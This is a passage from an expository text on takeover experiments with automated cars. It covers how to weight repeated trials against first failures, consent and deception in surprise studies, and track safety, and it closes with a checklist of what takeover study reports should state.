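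The starting estimate can also carry too much weight. Suppose that drivers in an experiment missed 20 of 1,200 repeated trials, and that drivers in service then miss 3 of their first 30 failures. Adding the counts together gives a miss rate of 1.9%, even though drivers in service missed 10%, because the repeated trials far outnumber the more relevant failures in service. An analyst should therefore give the repeated trials much less weight, or use them only for later failures. Even with a good method, customers who didn't agree to take part in an experiment bear the risk while the data are collected.

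### Surprising people in moving cars

A first-failure study works only if participants don't know what is coming, so they can't give fully informed consent. Researchers can ask them to agree that some details will stay secret until the end, then explain everything and offer to delete their data. Both steps can affect the result, because a consent form that mentions secret details gives participants a hint, and people who crashed may be more likely to withdraw their data. The researchers should report how many participants withdrew theirs.

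Hock and colleagues describe a similar conflict over simulator sickness. They advise against telling participants that the simulation may cause vomiting, because people who expect to feel sick are more likely to become sick. Leaving out the warning may spare some participants from sickness, but it also leaves them less informed about a risk they are about to take. They also say that participants are poor judges of when to stop, and suggest that the experimenter keep asking participants how they feel.

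On a track, the main concern is injury. Wiggerich's participants signed a consent form, got a safety briefing and drove at moderate speed with no other traffic. Under EUCAR's code, real-world tests need adequate precautions, particularly when the participants are not trained drivers. These precautions limit what the study can show. A collision with a dummy at 60 km/h is survivable, but a driver who fails at that speed has had more time to react than a driver at 120 km/h would have over the same distance.

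De Winter and colleagues ask why anyone may sell a car that is too dangerous for a takeover experiment. The rarity of real failures is only a partial answer, because a large fleet can still have many failures even when the risk to each driver is low. A million cars with the hypothetical design from the discussion of formal verification would have 3,000 failures a year, with real obstacles instead of dummies. That is ten times as many failures as in a study with 300 participants.

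The question is hardest for a manufacturer that claims a very high *p*. If 9,999 out of 10,000 drivers took over in time, surprising 300 of them would probably cause no crashes, and an ethics board that believed the figure would have little reason to refuse the experiment. A refusal suggests that the board doubts the figure. A manufacturer that claims only that 95% of drivers take over and that failures are extremely rare can consistently agree that the experiment is too dangerous and still defend the car, because its safety argument rests mainly on the failure rate.

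Withholding information raises a similar problem. Researchers who know that a car ignores stopped vehicles at high speed may feel obliged to tell their participants. If so, the manufacturer is at least as obliged to tell its customers, who face the same hazard without a safety briefing or an experimenter beside them. Once the manufacturer has told them, researchers can tell participants without making the study less realistic.

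### What a report must state

Before anyone uses a takeover figure in a safety argument, the report behind it should state:

- the system, the type of failure, the time budget and whether there was a takeover request
- how many people met a first failure and how many of them crashed or never responded, with the upper bound on the miss rate
- the full instructions, any practice takeovers, and how many participants suspected a failure
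- how long participants had used this system or similar ones, and any failures they had already met
- who the participants were, how the researchers recruited them, and how many dropped out, withdrew or were excluded
- the pass criterion, when the researchers set it, and any earlier tests that the system failed
- the full range of takeover times, including the slowest
- any correction for repeated trials, with the data and assumptions behind it.
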